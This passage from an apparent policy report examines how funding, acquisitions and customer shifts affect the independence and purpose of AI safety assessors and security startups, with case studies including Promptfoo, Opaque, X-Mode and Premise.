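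Even when donations fund an assessor, the developer still controls access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information, and each then approved what METR could disclose. A nonprofit that lost a developer's trust would lose no fee, but it might be unable to do the next report. Bak-Coleman adds that donors may have stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 does not require anyone to disclose those stakes. Even if a donor whose fortune depends on an AI developer's shares never interfered, the assessor would have reason to wonder how the donor would react.

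Nonprofit funding therefore removes the pressure on assessors to grow and sell, and can remove the need to charge developers a fee, but developers can still influence them in other ways.

### Who should choose and pay the assessors

Paying evaluators from a common pool, as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors, would avoid having each AI developer pay its own evaluator, at little cost to developers. Apollo's team of six would cost $2.4 million a year if each person cost $400,000. Similar teams working all year at five developers would cost $12 million. That could support a nonprofit or a staff-owned firm, but it is too little to attract most venture funds.

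A developer that can choose its assessors can reject a strict one, even if it doesn't pay them directly. A public body could assign assessors instead. It would also have to take over security vetting, because developers have good reason to worry about giving strangers access to secret models. OpenAI's right to screen Transluce's staff for security is reasonable, but OpenAI could also use it to keep out a critic.

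Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the supply of qualified assessors. If 60 of 100 qualified assessors had left one of five developers in the past four years, 12 from each, a rule barring them only from assessing their former employer would leave each developer with 88 possible assessors. Barring them from assessing competitors as well would leave only 40. Bak-Coleman describes a compromise from American heart medicine, where the committees that write treatment guidelines let members with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. Similarly, an assessor with a recent tie could help design the tests while somebody else wrote the conclusions.

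An assigned assessor also needs a legal right of access. The AI Act partly provides this. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access, including to source code. It can use this power if the developer's own information is insufficient or if it is investigating a serious risk. This is closer to an inspection after a warning than to a regular audit, but the developer cannot choose a more lenient assessor.

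A law that requires AI companies to hire an assessor, but doesn't control who the assessor is or what it examines, could make matters worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a developer whose model had caused harm might point to a certificate from a lenient assessor. As a remedy, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to prove or disprove specific safety claims and publish the results. A second team could then recheck the same claims, which is much harder to do with a general judgement that a model is safe.

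Regulators would also need to stop assessors from reviewing their own work. Since 2002, American law has barred the auditor of a listed company from keeping that company's books. A similar rule for AI would let Goodfire help OpenAI debug a training run or assess the resulting model, but not both. Goodfire would probably choose the debugging, which is likely to pay better.

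## What happens when a larger company buys the startup

Most venture exits are acquisitions, so a larger company will probably buy a safety startup that succeeds. The new owner may sell the product to far more people than the startup could reach, or stop selling it. Economists know most about this from the drug industry, where records show when work on a particular drug stops.

### How often buyers drop what they bought

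A killer acquisition is a purchase intended to stop the development of a competing product. Suppose an established drug company expects $100 million in profit from its main drug. A startup could spend $20 million to finish a rival drug, which would earn the startup $40 million and reduce the established company's profit to $50 million. The startup would finish the drug, because it would gain $20 million after paying for development.

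If the established company owned both drugs, it might earn $110 million from them, since most patients on the new drug would otherwise have taken the old one. It would not spend $20 million to gain $10 million, so it would abandon the new drug. Buying the startup would still protect $50 million of the established company's profit, and the startup's owners would accept anything over $20 million. At a price of $35 million, both sides would gain, but patients would never get the new drug.

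In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma looked for this pattern in more than 16,000 drug projects, which they could follow through changes of owner. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease by the same mechanism. In a typical year, 17.5 per cent of the purchased projects without an overlap showed some sign of development. The rate for those with an overlap was 13.4 per cent, which is 23.4 per cent lower. The two groups had progressed at similar rates before the purchases.

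To estimate how many purchases were killer acquisitions, the researchers assumed that killer acquirers never continue the work and that all other overlapping buyers continue it at the normal rate of 17.5 per cent. On those assumptions, 23.4 per cent of overlapping purchases were killer acquisitions. Overlapping purchases made up 22.7 per cent of the total, so killer acquisitions were about 5.3 per cent of all purchases. That share rises to 7.4 per cent if the normal rate is instead 19.9 per cent, the rate for projects that nobody bought. The two estimates correspond to a range of 46 to 63 drug company purchases a year. A different method, which counts only projects with no progress after the sale, gives at least 29.

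Several other findings suggest that the buyers meant to stop the work. The drop was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs and among buyers whose own patents had many years left, since these buyers had the most profit to protect. Overlapping purchases also clustered just below the price at which American companies must notify the competition authorities. Buyers do not seem to have wanted the staff, since only 22 per cent of the startups' inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did produced about 30 per cent fewer patents than before. The drop was similar among startups with only one drug, so it did not happen simply because buyers kept the best of several projects.

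However, the study infers motives from a pattern and cannot identify which purchases were killer acquisitions. Economists Incorporated's *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry* points out that companies have legitimate reasons to stop work on a drug, and that nobody knows how many of the abandoned drugs would have reached the market. Cunningham and her co-authors consider their estimated share a lower bound, because a buyer intent on killing a drug might do a little work on it first.

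Software companies shut down far more of the products they buy, but apparently for other reasons. Gautier and Lamesch (2021), in *Mergers in the Digital Economy*, examined the 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. The buyers shut down most of the products, usually because they wanted the technology or the staff for their own products. Gautier and Lamesch thought only one purchase might have been a killer acquisition.

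The number of "killer acquisitions" depends on how the term is defined. *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) notes that some economists use it only when the buyer discontinues the product, while others include any purchase that removes a competitor. Google's purchase of the fitness tracker company Fitbit fits the second definition better. Google was probably already developing a rival device when it bought Fitbit, and it kept selling Fitbit's trackers afterward, though it closed the online dashboard in 2024.

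Buyers can also damage a product without meaning to. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) found that acquisitions made inventors leave sooner, and that those who stayed became less productive. The researchers suspect that most of this disruption was unintended. A pathogen detector that stops improving because its designers have resigned leaves people just as exposed as one the buyer shelved deliberately.

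### Why investors want buyers

A ban on such purchases could prevent some safety products from ever existing. Suppose a startup needs $40 million and has a 10 per cent chance of becoming an independent company worth $300 million. Its expected value is $30 million, so investors turn it down. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that a larger company buys it for $100 million, the expected value rises to $50 million and investors fund it. Even if half of the possible buyers would close the product, it has a 20 per cent chance of surviving (10 per cent in an independent company and 10 per cent under a buyer), compared with zero if the startup is never funded.

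Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether killer acquisitions harm society overall, because the prospect of a sale may encourage people to start companies. But it encourages founders only if the buyer pays more than the startup was worth on its own. It may also lead them to develop close copies of existing products, which threaten established companies most and are therefore the easiest to sell to them. A safety startup hoping to be bought might similarly build another chatbot filter instead of a safeguard that no large company sells.

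Studies of technology companies differ on whether an acquisition raises or lowers investment in similar startups. *Big Tech Platform Acquisitions of Start-ups and Venture Capital Funding for Innovation* (Prado and Bauer, 2022) found that venture investment in an industry segment rose for a while after one of the largest technology companies bought a startup there. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) found that investment in similar startups fell after major purchases by Google and Facebook. These findings could both be right, because a purchase shows investors that large companies are buying but also gives the remaining startups a much stronger competitor. The first effect probably matters more when there are many possible buyers. Investors in many cleantech companies could not sell their stakes for lack of buyers.

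### Telling the outcomes apart

A year or two after the sale, it is more useful to check who can still get the protection and whether it still works than to rely on the buyer's promises or the product's name. Buyers nearly always promise to invest in the product, and a healthy product can look dead because it has been renamed.

| Outcome | What an outsider would find |
|---|---|
| Wider distribution | People can get the protection without buying the new owner's other products, it keeps up with new threats, and more people use it than before |
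| Absorption | The protection survives, but only inside the buyer's own products or operations |
| Neglect | People can still get the product, but updates slow down and it misses new threats |
| Closure | Nobody gets the protection any more |

In a killer acquisition, the buyer shuts down the startup's product to prevent competition, a motive outsiders can seldom prove. An acquisition can also affect groups of users differently. If a buyer gives a monitoring tool to its own ten million customers and stops selling it to anyone else, most users are better off, but a hospital that depends on a rival supplier loses the tool's protection.

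### Six AI security startups

Between August 2024 and September 2025, established security and networking companies bought at least six startups that protect AI systems. Most sold both tools that attack a customer's AI system to find its weaknesses and filters that sit between the system and its users to block dangerous requests and answers. Dangerous requests include prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads.

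Most of the buyers announced no price, so the table relies on press reports.

| Startup | Buyer | Announced | Price | What became of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | About $400 million (estimate) | Became part of Cisco AI Defense |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | $650–700 million (estimate) | Became part of Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto's AI security product |
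| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | August 2025 | About $250 million (estimate) | SentinelOne sells it as part of its security platform |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million (reported) | Became F5 AI Guardrails and F5 AI Red Team |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | About $300 million (estimate) | Became part of Check Point's AI security range |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | About $260 million (estimate) | Became part of CrowdStrike's AI detection and response product |

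None of these looks like a killer acquisition. The buyers wanted something to sell in a new, fast-growing market, and most had little AI security business to protect. Palo Alto had already begun selling AI protection, so its purchase comes closest to the overlap in the drug study, but it built Protect AI's tools into its own product. All six prices were well above the level at which companies usually have to report a deal to the American authorities, whereas the suspicious drug purchases clustered just below it.

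It is harder to say whether these purchases brought the products to more customers or merely absorbed them, because the buyers haven't published how many customers used each product before and after the sale. A bank that already uses CrowdStrike can now add AI protection without vetting a new supplier, and CrowdStrike has far more salespeople than Pangea had. But a company that bought protection from a small independent supplier may now face a sales team that wants to sell it a whole platform.

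The work that the startups gave away is most at risk of neglect. Protect AI, for example, ran a programme, huntr, that paid researchers to find flaws in open-source AI software. Many people who benefit when those flaws are fixed will never be Palo Alto customers. The number of flaws huntr pays for each year would therefore be a better measure than Prisma AIRS sales of whether Palo Alto has kept up that work.

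Investors' returns can't be calculated from the sale price alone, because founders and employees also own part of the company. CalypsoAI raised just over $40 million and sold for a reported $180 million, about 4.5 times the capital raised. If investors held 60 per cent, they would have received $108 million between them, or about 2.7 times their money.

Returns would also have varied between investors. Suppose one fund paid $2 million in CalypsoAI's first year, 2018, for shares that came to 8 per cent of the company by the time of the sale. It would receive $14.4 million, or 7.2 times its money. A second fund that paid $20 million for 20 per cent two years before the sale would receive $36 million, or 1.8 times its money. Yet both would have earned an annual return of about a third, because the first fund held its shares for seven years and the second for two.

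Together the six startups sold for about $2 billion, or $344 million each on average. A fund that owned 12 per cent of an average one would have received about $41 million. A $200 million fund that wants to triple its money would need nearly 15 such sales, while a $20 million fund with the same goal would need only two. The sales are therefore good evidence that small funds can make money from AI security, but they are less encouraging for large funds.

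### OpenAI and Promptfoo

A security company that buys an AI testing tool can sell it to anyone who uses AI, while an AI developer that buys one also makes some of the systems the tool tests.

Promptfoo began as an open-source project that Ian Webster built on nights and weekends, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Developers use it to send an AI application large numbers of test questions and simulated attacks before release. OpenAI agreed to buy the company in March 2026 for an undisclosed price. By then, more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and 130,000 were active each month, according to Webster and D'Angelo's *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. Customers included teams at more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies.

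OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents. It also promised to keep the tool open source under its existing licence, so its stated plan was not simply absorption.

OpenAI seems to have kept that promise so far. Cankurt's guide to the tool, *Promptfoo*, updated in November 2026, describes the core as still free and open source and lists support for models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled its own competing product, the hosted testing service Evals, to shut down on 30 November and recommended Promptfoo as a replacement. This is the reverse of a killer acquisition, in which the buyer drops the product it bought to protect its own.

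Eight months after the sale, Promptfoo looks like a case of wider distribution, although it is too early to rule out neglect. A list of supported models doesn't show how well the tool works with each one. A better check would be to compare how long Promptfoo takes to support new models from OpenAI and from its rivals, before and after the sale. If it supported OpenAI's models on the day of release but took a month to support Google's, a company in a hurry might choose OpenAI's model because it couldn't test Google's in time.

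The buyer's rivals could also cause the problem. Ona, a cloud service for running coding agents, told customers during its own sale that it expected to lose access to Anthropic's models before the deal closed, and it moved their automated jobs to OpenAI models. Anthropic had not asked Ona to cut off customers who paid Anthropic directly, but Ona wasn't confident that they would keep their access either. Promptfoo's users could face the same uncertainty if another developer decided not to support a tool that OpenAI owns.

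OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo matters less than its ownership of an assessor would, because Promptfoo's users choose the tests, run them on their own applications and can read the code. If OpenAI removed a test that its models tended to fail, somebody could notice and restore it in a separate copy, which the licence allows. But that copy would need programmers to maintain it, and PHP's difficulties show how hard it can be to pay for such work.

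### Anthropic and Opaque

Opaque Systems sold software for confidential computing, which can hide data from a server's owner and prove what the server is running. In February 2026 the company raised $24 million at a valuation of about $300 million, bringing its total funding to $55.5 million (OPAQUE, 2026). Three months later, SiliconANGLE (2026) listed Anthropic, the software company ServiceNow and the consultancy Accenture among Opaque's customers.

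Anthropic bought Opaque Systems in October (Kovacs, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, 2026). It plans to use Opaque's technology and staff to make its AI agents' work more secure, according to LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026). Mimura (2026) reports in Japanese that Opaque is moving to close its business, although its open-source work will continue.

Anthropic's purchase of Opaque is absorption for Anthropic's users, who may get better protection for their data. It looks more like closure for Opaque's other customers, who will have to find another supplier. Anthropic also bought Vercept, whose AI agent could operate a Mac remotely, in February and gave customers 30 days to leave before shutting the product down, according to Çıtak (2026). The loss is more serious for Opaque's customers, who used its product to check how AI systems handle their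 data, than for Vercept's, who lost a convenience.

The loss could have been larger if Opaque had kept control of TRACE, its specification for proving what an AI system ran, which rules it followed and how it used sensitive data. Opaque gave TRACE to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software projects, so that "no single company gets to define what counts as proof". Anthropic therefore does not control the specification, and another company can build a product on it. It is uncertain whether any company will, because the engineers who know TRACE best may now be working on Anthropic's own systems.

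This could have happened without Anthropic wanting to weaken outside checks. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models two rivals that can each buy a startup from an unrelated market for its staff. The buyer benefits partly by keeping the staff from its rival, so it may buy the startup even if they would have been more useful where they were. Specialists in AI verification are scarce and every leading developer could use them, so this is a real danger for startups that serve several developers. OpenAI's talks about buying Goodfire, which sells to rival developers, raised the same concern.

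When a security company buys a startup that checks AI systems, customers mostly risk paying more or having less choice. When an AI developer buys it, outsiders may lose an independent source of information about that developer, even if the product improves. Investors have no particular reason to prefer the security company, and the developer may well offer more. A founder who wants the checks to stay independent would have to arrange that before an offer comes, either by giving away the essential parts, as Opaque did, or by writing limits on a sale into the company's charter.

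### Occidental and Carbon Engineering

The company that bought Carbon Engineering, a clean energy startup founded in Canada in 2009, had the money to build what the startup could not. Carbon Engineering had developed a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Fans blow air across a liquid that absorbs the carbon dioxide, and later steps bind it into solid pellets and heat them to release the pure gas for storage underground.

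The oil company Occidental Petroleum agreed to buy Carbon Engineering in August 2023 for $1.1 billion, in three roughly equal yearly payments. If the investors could have earned 10 per cent a year elsewhere, those payments were worth about $1 billion on the day of the sale. The sale came 14 years after the company started, which is longer than the planned life of a typical venture fund.

Occidental was already an investor in Carbon Engineering and had begun building Stratos, a large plant in Texas that uses the startup's technology. The plant was estimated to cost $1.3 billion, more than Occidental paid for the whole company. Occidental could secure a $550 million commitment from the asset manager BlackRock and sell carbon removal to customers such as Microsoft. A startup would have struggled to do either on that scale. If Occidental builds more plants, the technology will be used in far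 more places than Carbon Engineering could have managed alone.

The test needs adjusting here because the people protected do not use the product. It should measure how much carbon dioxide the purchase keeps out of the air, minus any extra that Occidental's oil adds. Occidental's chief executive, Vicki Hollub, has said the technology could help preserve the oil industry for decades. The company can also pump captured carbon dioxide into old oil fields to force out more oil.

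Stratos is designed to capture up to 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Customers emit roughly that much by burning one day's worth of Occidental's oil and gas. If governments or investors let Occidental produce even 1 per cent more because of the plant, the extra emissions would be more than three times what the plant could capture.

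## Histories of companies that changed their purpose or customers

A startup's managers can abandon its purpose without a change of ownership, either by changing the product or by selling the same product to people who want it for something else.

The seven companies compared here all took money from outside investors, and filings, regulators or news organisations recorded how each one changed. Several did not begin with a safety product, but are included because few safety startups are old enough to have much of a history. The facts to look for are the original purpose, preferably in the company's own words, the event that changed it, who pushed for the change, how much revenue the new work brought in, and whether anybody lost protection. The revenue figures are often missing because private companies seldom publish revenue by type of customer. Critics also accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of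 drifting from their original purpose, but those disputes are largely about the companies' legal structures.

### Amyris and Crusoe

Scientists from the University of California, Berkeley, founded Amyris in 2003. They used money from the Gates Foundation to engineer yeast that made an ingredient of the malaria drug artemisinin. They then altered the yeast to turn sugar into farnesene, an oil that refiners can make into diesel. Venture firms including Khosla Ventures and Kleiner Perkins paid for the move into fuel, and the company hired John Melo from BP as chief executive.

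When Amyris listed on the stock market in 2010, it described its business as replacing petroleum in fuels and chemicals, but most of its revenue that year came from reselling other companies' ethanol. Its own fuel cost far more than ordinary diesel and production fell well short of its forecasts, so in early 2012 Amyris announced that it would concentrate on products with higher margins. One was squalane, a moisturiser that manufacturers traditionally extracted from shark livers. Few drivers will pay extra for diesel made from sugar, but squalane adds little to the price of a $50 jar of face cream.

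By 2022 more than half of Amyris's revenue came from consumer brands, mainly in cosmetics. The company still lost over $500 million that year, and it filed for bankruptcy in August 2023. The move into cosmetics spared some sharks, whose liver oil is a source of the ingredient squalane, but it ended most of what Amyris might have done for cleaner transport. Its fuel had no buyers at a price that covered its cost, a common problem for cleantech companies that made new fuels and materials, so investors were not obviously to blame. The malaria project, which donors had funded, did reach large-scale production. Amyris licensed its yeast without royalties, and the drug company Sanofi began using it to make the drug ingredient artemisinin in 2013, although cheap artemisinin from plants soon undercut it.

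Crusoe changed because a much larger market opened up. Oil wells often produce gas too far from a pipeline to sell, so operators burn it in flares, which let some of the methane escape. Crusoe, founded in 2018, put generators and computers beside the wells. The generators burned the gas more completely than a flare would, and the computers used the power to mine bitcoin. The company said its mission was to "align the future of computing with the future of the climate".

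Crusoe also rented out computers for AI, and demand for them soon grew enormously. In March 2025 it agreed to sell its bitcoin business, including more than 400 mobile data centres, to the bitcoin company NYDIG. Crusoe is now best known for building a vast data centre campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. Its new mission, to "accelerate the abundance of energy and intelligence", does not mention the climate.

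The gas-burning sites went to a new owner, NYDIG, instead of closing, so the original benefit may have survived. But NYDIG has little reason to keep a site running if mining there becomes unprofitable. The Abilene campus also has a gas-fired power plant of about 360 megawatts. Any estimate of the change's effect on the climate would have to include that plant's emissions as well as the methane that the old sites still keep out of the air.

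### Planet Labs and Skydio

Three former NASA scientists founded Planet Labs in 2010 to photograph the whole Earth every day with small, cheap satellites. Planet Labs' *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report, gives the mission as using space "to help life on Earth" and lists deforestation, farming, climate change and biodiversity among the main uses of its images. Planet is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to help bring about a "more sustainable, secure and prosperous world", where "secure" is broad enough to include work for military customers.

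Defence and intelligence customers now provide most of Planet Labs' revenue. The company's *Delivered Record Quarterly Revenue of $94 Million, up 42% YoY* reports total revenue of $94.2 million for the quarter that ended in April 2026, the first of its 2027 financial year. Commercial customers paid $17 million of that and civil government agencies $16 million, according to Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026). That leaves about $61 million, or 65 per cent, from defence and intelligence.

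Planet Labs' revenue rose by about a quarter to $308 million in the year to January 2026, according to *Planet Reports Financial Results for Fourth Quarter and Full Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). MarketBeat reported that civil government revenue was flat and commercial revenue fell, so defence revenue must have grown by more than the total increase. The chief executive, Will Marshall, said he had expected the commercial decline because Planet was concentrating on large government customers and agriculture was difficult.

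Planet's civil business was in trouble partly because a contract with Norway had ended. Norway had paid for images of tropical forests that anyone could use for free. Meanwhile, European governments worried about Russia were looking for satellites, and the Swedish armed forces signed a contract that Planet valued at about $100 million. Marshall told investors that European demand was "all" driven by geopolitics.

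Planet can sell the same picture any number of times, so a forest ranger can still buy images that an army also buys. However, customers' interests can conflict in a war. In April 2026 Planet announced an indefinite hold on images of the Middle East, backdated to 9 March, because of the fighting in Iran and Lebanon. Marshall said in June that critics had mischaracterised the policy. He said core customers still had immediate access, and the delay applied to publishing images that could endanger military operations. Media clients could get images as needed if Planet saw no security problem.

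A good argument for some delay is that a fresh picture of an airfield could help somebody attack it. But Planet says in its annual report that its images help the media and nonprofits report the facts, and that this openness encourages peace. A journalist who wanted to show that a strike had hit a hospital now depended on Planet's permission. Altagrove's account does not suggest that military customers demanded the hold, but Planet earns about two thirds of its revenue from defence, so it has a strong reason to take their worries seriously.

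Skydio, an American drone maker founded in 2014, did not start with a comparable public purpose. Its first drone, released in 2018 for $2,499, followed and filmed skiers and cyclists. The Chinese company DJI dominated the consumer drone market with cheaper products. In 2022 the US Army chose Skydio to supply small reconnaissance drones under a contract worth up to $99.8 million, and police forces were also buying its drones. Skydio stopped selling to consumers in August 2023, saying its business and government customers needed its full attention.

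Skydio's drones probably protect more people now than when they filmed skiers, since police can use them to look for a gunman before entering a building. Police can also use them to watch a protest, so the overall effect on safety depends on the rules each force follows. Selling to governments also created a new risk for Skydio's other customers. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio for selling drones to Taiwan, where Skydio said its only customer was the fire service. The sanctions cut off its battery supply, and for several months Skydio could provide only one battery with each drone.

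### Venture money for defence and what the Pentagon buys

Investors now put much more money into defence, the market that Planet and Skydio entered. Struta (2026), using data from S&P Global, puts venture funding for defence startups at $29 billion in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 total. The number of deals rose from 414 in 2020 to a peak of 629 in 2024. Some of the money is concentrated in very few companies. In March 2026, the weapons maker Anduril was reportedly raising $4 billion at a valuation of $60 billion.

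European startups in defence, security and resilience raised $8.7 billion in 2025, 55 per cent more than the year before, according to Dealroom and NATO Innovation Fund's *Defence, Security and Resilience in Europe* (2026). But that total includes quantum computing and a $600 million round for a London company that uses AI to discover drugs. All the growth came from later rounds, while funding for the youngest companies fell 10 per cent. The NATO Innovation Fund has some reason to define these fields broadly, because it invests in them. Its definition also covers pandemic preparedness, so a biosecurity startup could attract this money without changing its product.

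The armed forces have been slower to buy. *VCs as Transition Partners* (MacGregor and Halcrow, 2024), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, reports that venture-backed companies won less than 1 per cent of Pentagon contracts in the 2023 financial year. The share was about the same in 2013 and in 2010, when there was little venture investment in defence. The figures come from Govini, which sells software to the Pentagon and so has an interest in how it buys technology.

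The Pentagon awards around $450 billion in contracts a year, so even 0.9 per cent would be about $4 billion, more than 30 times what the American government spent each year on wastewater monitoring during the pandemic. But a few companies, such as SpaceX and Palantir, can take much of that money, and the average startup may get nothing.

MacGregor and Halcrow blame much of the problem on timing. The Pentagon can take years to put a new product into its long-term budget, while a startup may have only one or two years of venture money left. Even a much better sensor may be useless to the military until somebody fits it into an existing aircraft. A safety company that turned to the Pentagon because civilian agencies were slow to pay could therefore run out of money before the Pentagon budgets for its product.

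MacGregor and Halcrow quote Mike Brown, a partner at the venture firm Shield Capital, who warned that investment would "dry up" unless more contracts went to startups, but investment reached a record instead. Investors may be betting on future orders, but venture-backed companies have also won some large contracts since the paper's data ended. Struta reports that Anduril took over an army headset programme worth $22 billion, so these companies' share of contracts may now be higher than in 2023.

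MacGregor and Halcrow's proposed remedy would give investors a larger part in choosing customers. They want venture firms to introduce their portfolio companies to military buyers and help them through the bureaucracy, as investors already do in commercial markets. Their list of firms involved in defence includes Lux Capital and Founders Fund, which both backed the biodefence startup Valthos. Such help could be valuable to Valthos, which already wants government customers, but the same introductions could start to change the purpose of a company that planned to sell detectors to hospitals. That change can start small, since the Air Force study found that a $50,000 award made later military contracts more likely.

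### X-Mode and the location of drunk students

Joshua Anton and Justin Washington launched the app Drunk Mode at the University of Virginia in 2012, according to The Cavalier Daily's *Drunk Mode app stops drunk dialing* (2015). The app stopped people from making calls they would regret, and later added features to help them stay safe on a night out and find their friends. By October 2015 it had almost a million users.

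Hardly any of those users had paid for the app. Anton told WTOP that about 10,000 people downloaded it in its first year, when it cost $1, so sales were about $10,000. By the time it had 1.3 million downloads, the company had 14 staff and had raised more than $1 million from investors. If each employee cost $50,000 a year, payroll alone would have used up $1 million in less than 18 months.

The locations of other apps' users turned out to be worth more. Anton's company became X-Mode and made regular payments to developers who added its code to their apps to collect their users' movements. In Loudoun Chamber's *Entrepreneur of the Year Finalist Spotlight* (2017), Anton said he was proud to have managed to "pivot a drunken safety app" into one of the largest location data providers. He had given about 5 per cent of the company to more than 20 advisers, some of whom, he said, had built and sold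 large data and advertising companies. They may have encouraged the change, but he described it as his team's achievement and did not mention any pressure from investors.

After the change, X-Mode "dedicated less resources to app development", according to Green in *So You Want To Build An App*, an article on the company's website. X-Mode eventually stopped publishing Drunk Mode.

X-Mode's buyers included military contractors, and it sold data directly to the US Air Force for $283,125 in 2019 and $140,000 in 2020, according to The Markup's *Gay/Bi Dating App, Muslim Prayer Apps Sold Data on People's Location* (2022). A former employee said that salespeople had yearly targets of $500,000 to $800,000, so the 2019 sale would have met between a third and a little over half of one salesperson's target. Military sales could therefore matter a great deal to a salesperson, though they were probably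 a small part of X-Mode's total revenue because it had hundreds of other clients.

Drunk Mode, an app that had helped students get home safely, became a way to collect information that might endanger them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, alleged that X-Mode never told the app's users that their data would go to government contractors for national security. The FTC's *X-Mode Social, Inc.; Public Comment* (2024) sets out this charge and six others. When it announced the settlement, the FTC said X-Mode's data could reveal visits to reproductive health clinics, places of worship and domestic abuse shelters.

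The FTC's order, which became final in April 2024, forbids X-Mode from selling data about sensitive places. Digital Envoy had bought X-Mode in August 2021, renamed it Outlogic and said it had stopped supplying American location data to military contractors. The Intercept (2022) found that Digital Envoy had contracts with the tax authorities and the Department of Homeland Security, but these do not prove that either agency bought X-Mode's data.

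### Premise and the shoppers who worked for the military

David Soloff and Joe Reisinger founded Premise Data in 2013 to provide more current economic figures than governments could. The company paid local people to photograph food, cigarettes and other goods in shops and record the prices. Some earned as much as $40 a week. It had raised $67 million by September 2015 (Fortune, 2015). Reisinger (2016) showed American government statisticians a version of Premise's price data made for the World Bank. Such figures can help protect people, because they may show a sudden rise in the price of bread, a possible sign of hunger, before official statistics do.

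Maury Blackman became chief executive of Premise in February 2018. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Premise was working for the American military, and published the company's sales pitch to special forces in Afghanistan. According to PetaPixel's *Photo App Turns Users Into Unwitting Spies for US Military* (2021), the newspaper said Premise had moved from development work to national security and was selling itself as a surveillance tool. Gizmodo's summary said the military had paid Premise millions of dollars, and that the company's app could gather data about phone masts and wifi networks while people did their tasks.

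Premise (2021) rejected much of this. The company said that it told workers it would sell their data to others, that it never collected information on individuals, and that it did not conduct surveillance. It also said that market research companies commonly keep their customers' names secret to avoid biased answers. That is a good reason to withhold a cereal company's name from a shopper, but a poor reason not to tell someone in a war zone that the buyer may be a foreign army.

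Two years later, according to Poulson, Blackman told a Californian court that Premise had military and intelligence clients, and that naming them could endanger workers "simply by virtue of having the Premise app on their phones". This evidence makes the company's position harder to defend. Premise had said in 2021 that it advised workers to do only what they were comfortable with, but workers could not judge a danger that the company was hiding from them.

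In Ukraine, workers who photographed locations for a project funded by the American military were accused of helping Russia choose targets, according to IAPP's *Data collection through mobile phone app raising safety concerns*. Blackman replied that the workers had gathered publicly accessible information and that Premise disclosed it might sell the data.

The court case also shows how military sales can threaten civilian ones. In 2019 Premise sued a former employee, Alex Pompe, alleging that he interfered with its Gates Foundation contract by warning the foundation about the company's secret work. Premise would have had less to fear from his warning if charities and armies did not object to sharing a supplier. Blackman described military and intelligence clients as only "a portion" of the total and gave no revenue figure. The documents do not show whether Premise sought those clients because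 development work paid too little, because investors wanted faster growth or because Blackman preferred national security work.

### Endgame and the market for exploits

The security company Endgame began by selling zero-day exploits, which are programs that use a flaw unknown to the software's maker, to military and intelligence agencies. An exploit works only while the flaw remains unfixed. Endgame therefore had a reason not to tell Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft's software, even though anyone else who found the flaw could use it against Microsoft's customers.

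In late 2012 Nathaniel Fick replaced Endgame's founder, Christopher Rouland, as chief executive. Fick was also an operating partner at Bessemer Venture Partners, one of Endgame's investors, and Rouland stayed on the board, according to Dark Reading's *Endgame Appoints New CEO*. Fick took the company out of the exploit business and began selling protection to businesses. Greenberg (2014), in *Inside Endgame*, quotes him: "The exploit business is a crummy business to be in." Fick said that business, reputation and his personal feelings had all favored the change.

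Fick was trying to improve Endgame's image when he said this, so his account of his feelings deserves some caution. The business reason is plausible regardless. Few customers can legally buy exploits, and an exploit can become worthless overnight if the software's maker fixes the flaw. Any company with computers might buy protection and renew the subscription each year.

Endgame became a credible security company. In 2018 the research firm Gartner ranked it third out of 21 vendors for the completeness of its plans, according to Elastic's *Endgame Named "Visionary" In Gartner Magic Quadrant For Endpoint Protection Platforms*. Elastic, which makes search software, bought Endgame in October 2019 for $234 million and made its technology part of a wider security product. The acquisition made the protection available to more people and gave the investors an exit.

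In August 2026 the White House allowed private companies to carry out offensive cyber operations, according to Risky Bulletin's *White House lets private companies carry out offensive cyber ops* (2026). If that work pays well and lasts for years, a startup that finds security flaws may be tempted to use them instead of reporting them, because it may earn more that way.

### The price of refusing

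Some app makers refused X-Mode's money or stopped taking it. X-Mode wrote to the gay dating app SCRUFF several times in 2017 and 2018, offering at least $100,000 a year for its users' location data. Over five years, SCRUFF would have earned at least $500,000 from data it was already collecting. Its chief executive, Eric Silverberg, ignored the offers. He told The Markup that selling such data put gay people at particular risk in many countries.

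Anuj Saluja, who developed Stock Trainer, an app for practising share trading, gave up less money but a larger share of his income. X-Mode had paid him $800 to $1,000 a month, about a quarter of his revenue. He stopped supplying users' location data in September 2019 because the app didn't need it, and called this "a hard decision". The Markup counts him among three developers who left after learning of X-Mode's military customers.

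Neither man was refusing a contract from an army. X-Mode's pitch to SCRUFF was about advertising, and app developers often did not know who the final buyers were. Still, Saluja's decision suggests why ownership matters. An independent developer can choose to accept a 25 per cent fall in revenue, but a founder who needs another round of venture funding would have to explain it to investors.

### Whether defence sales serve safety

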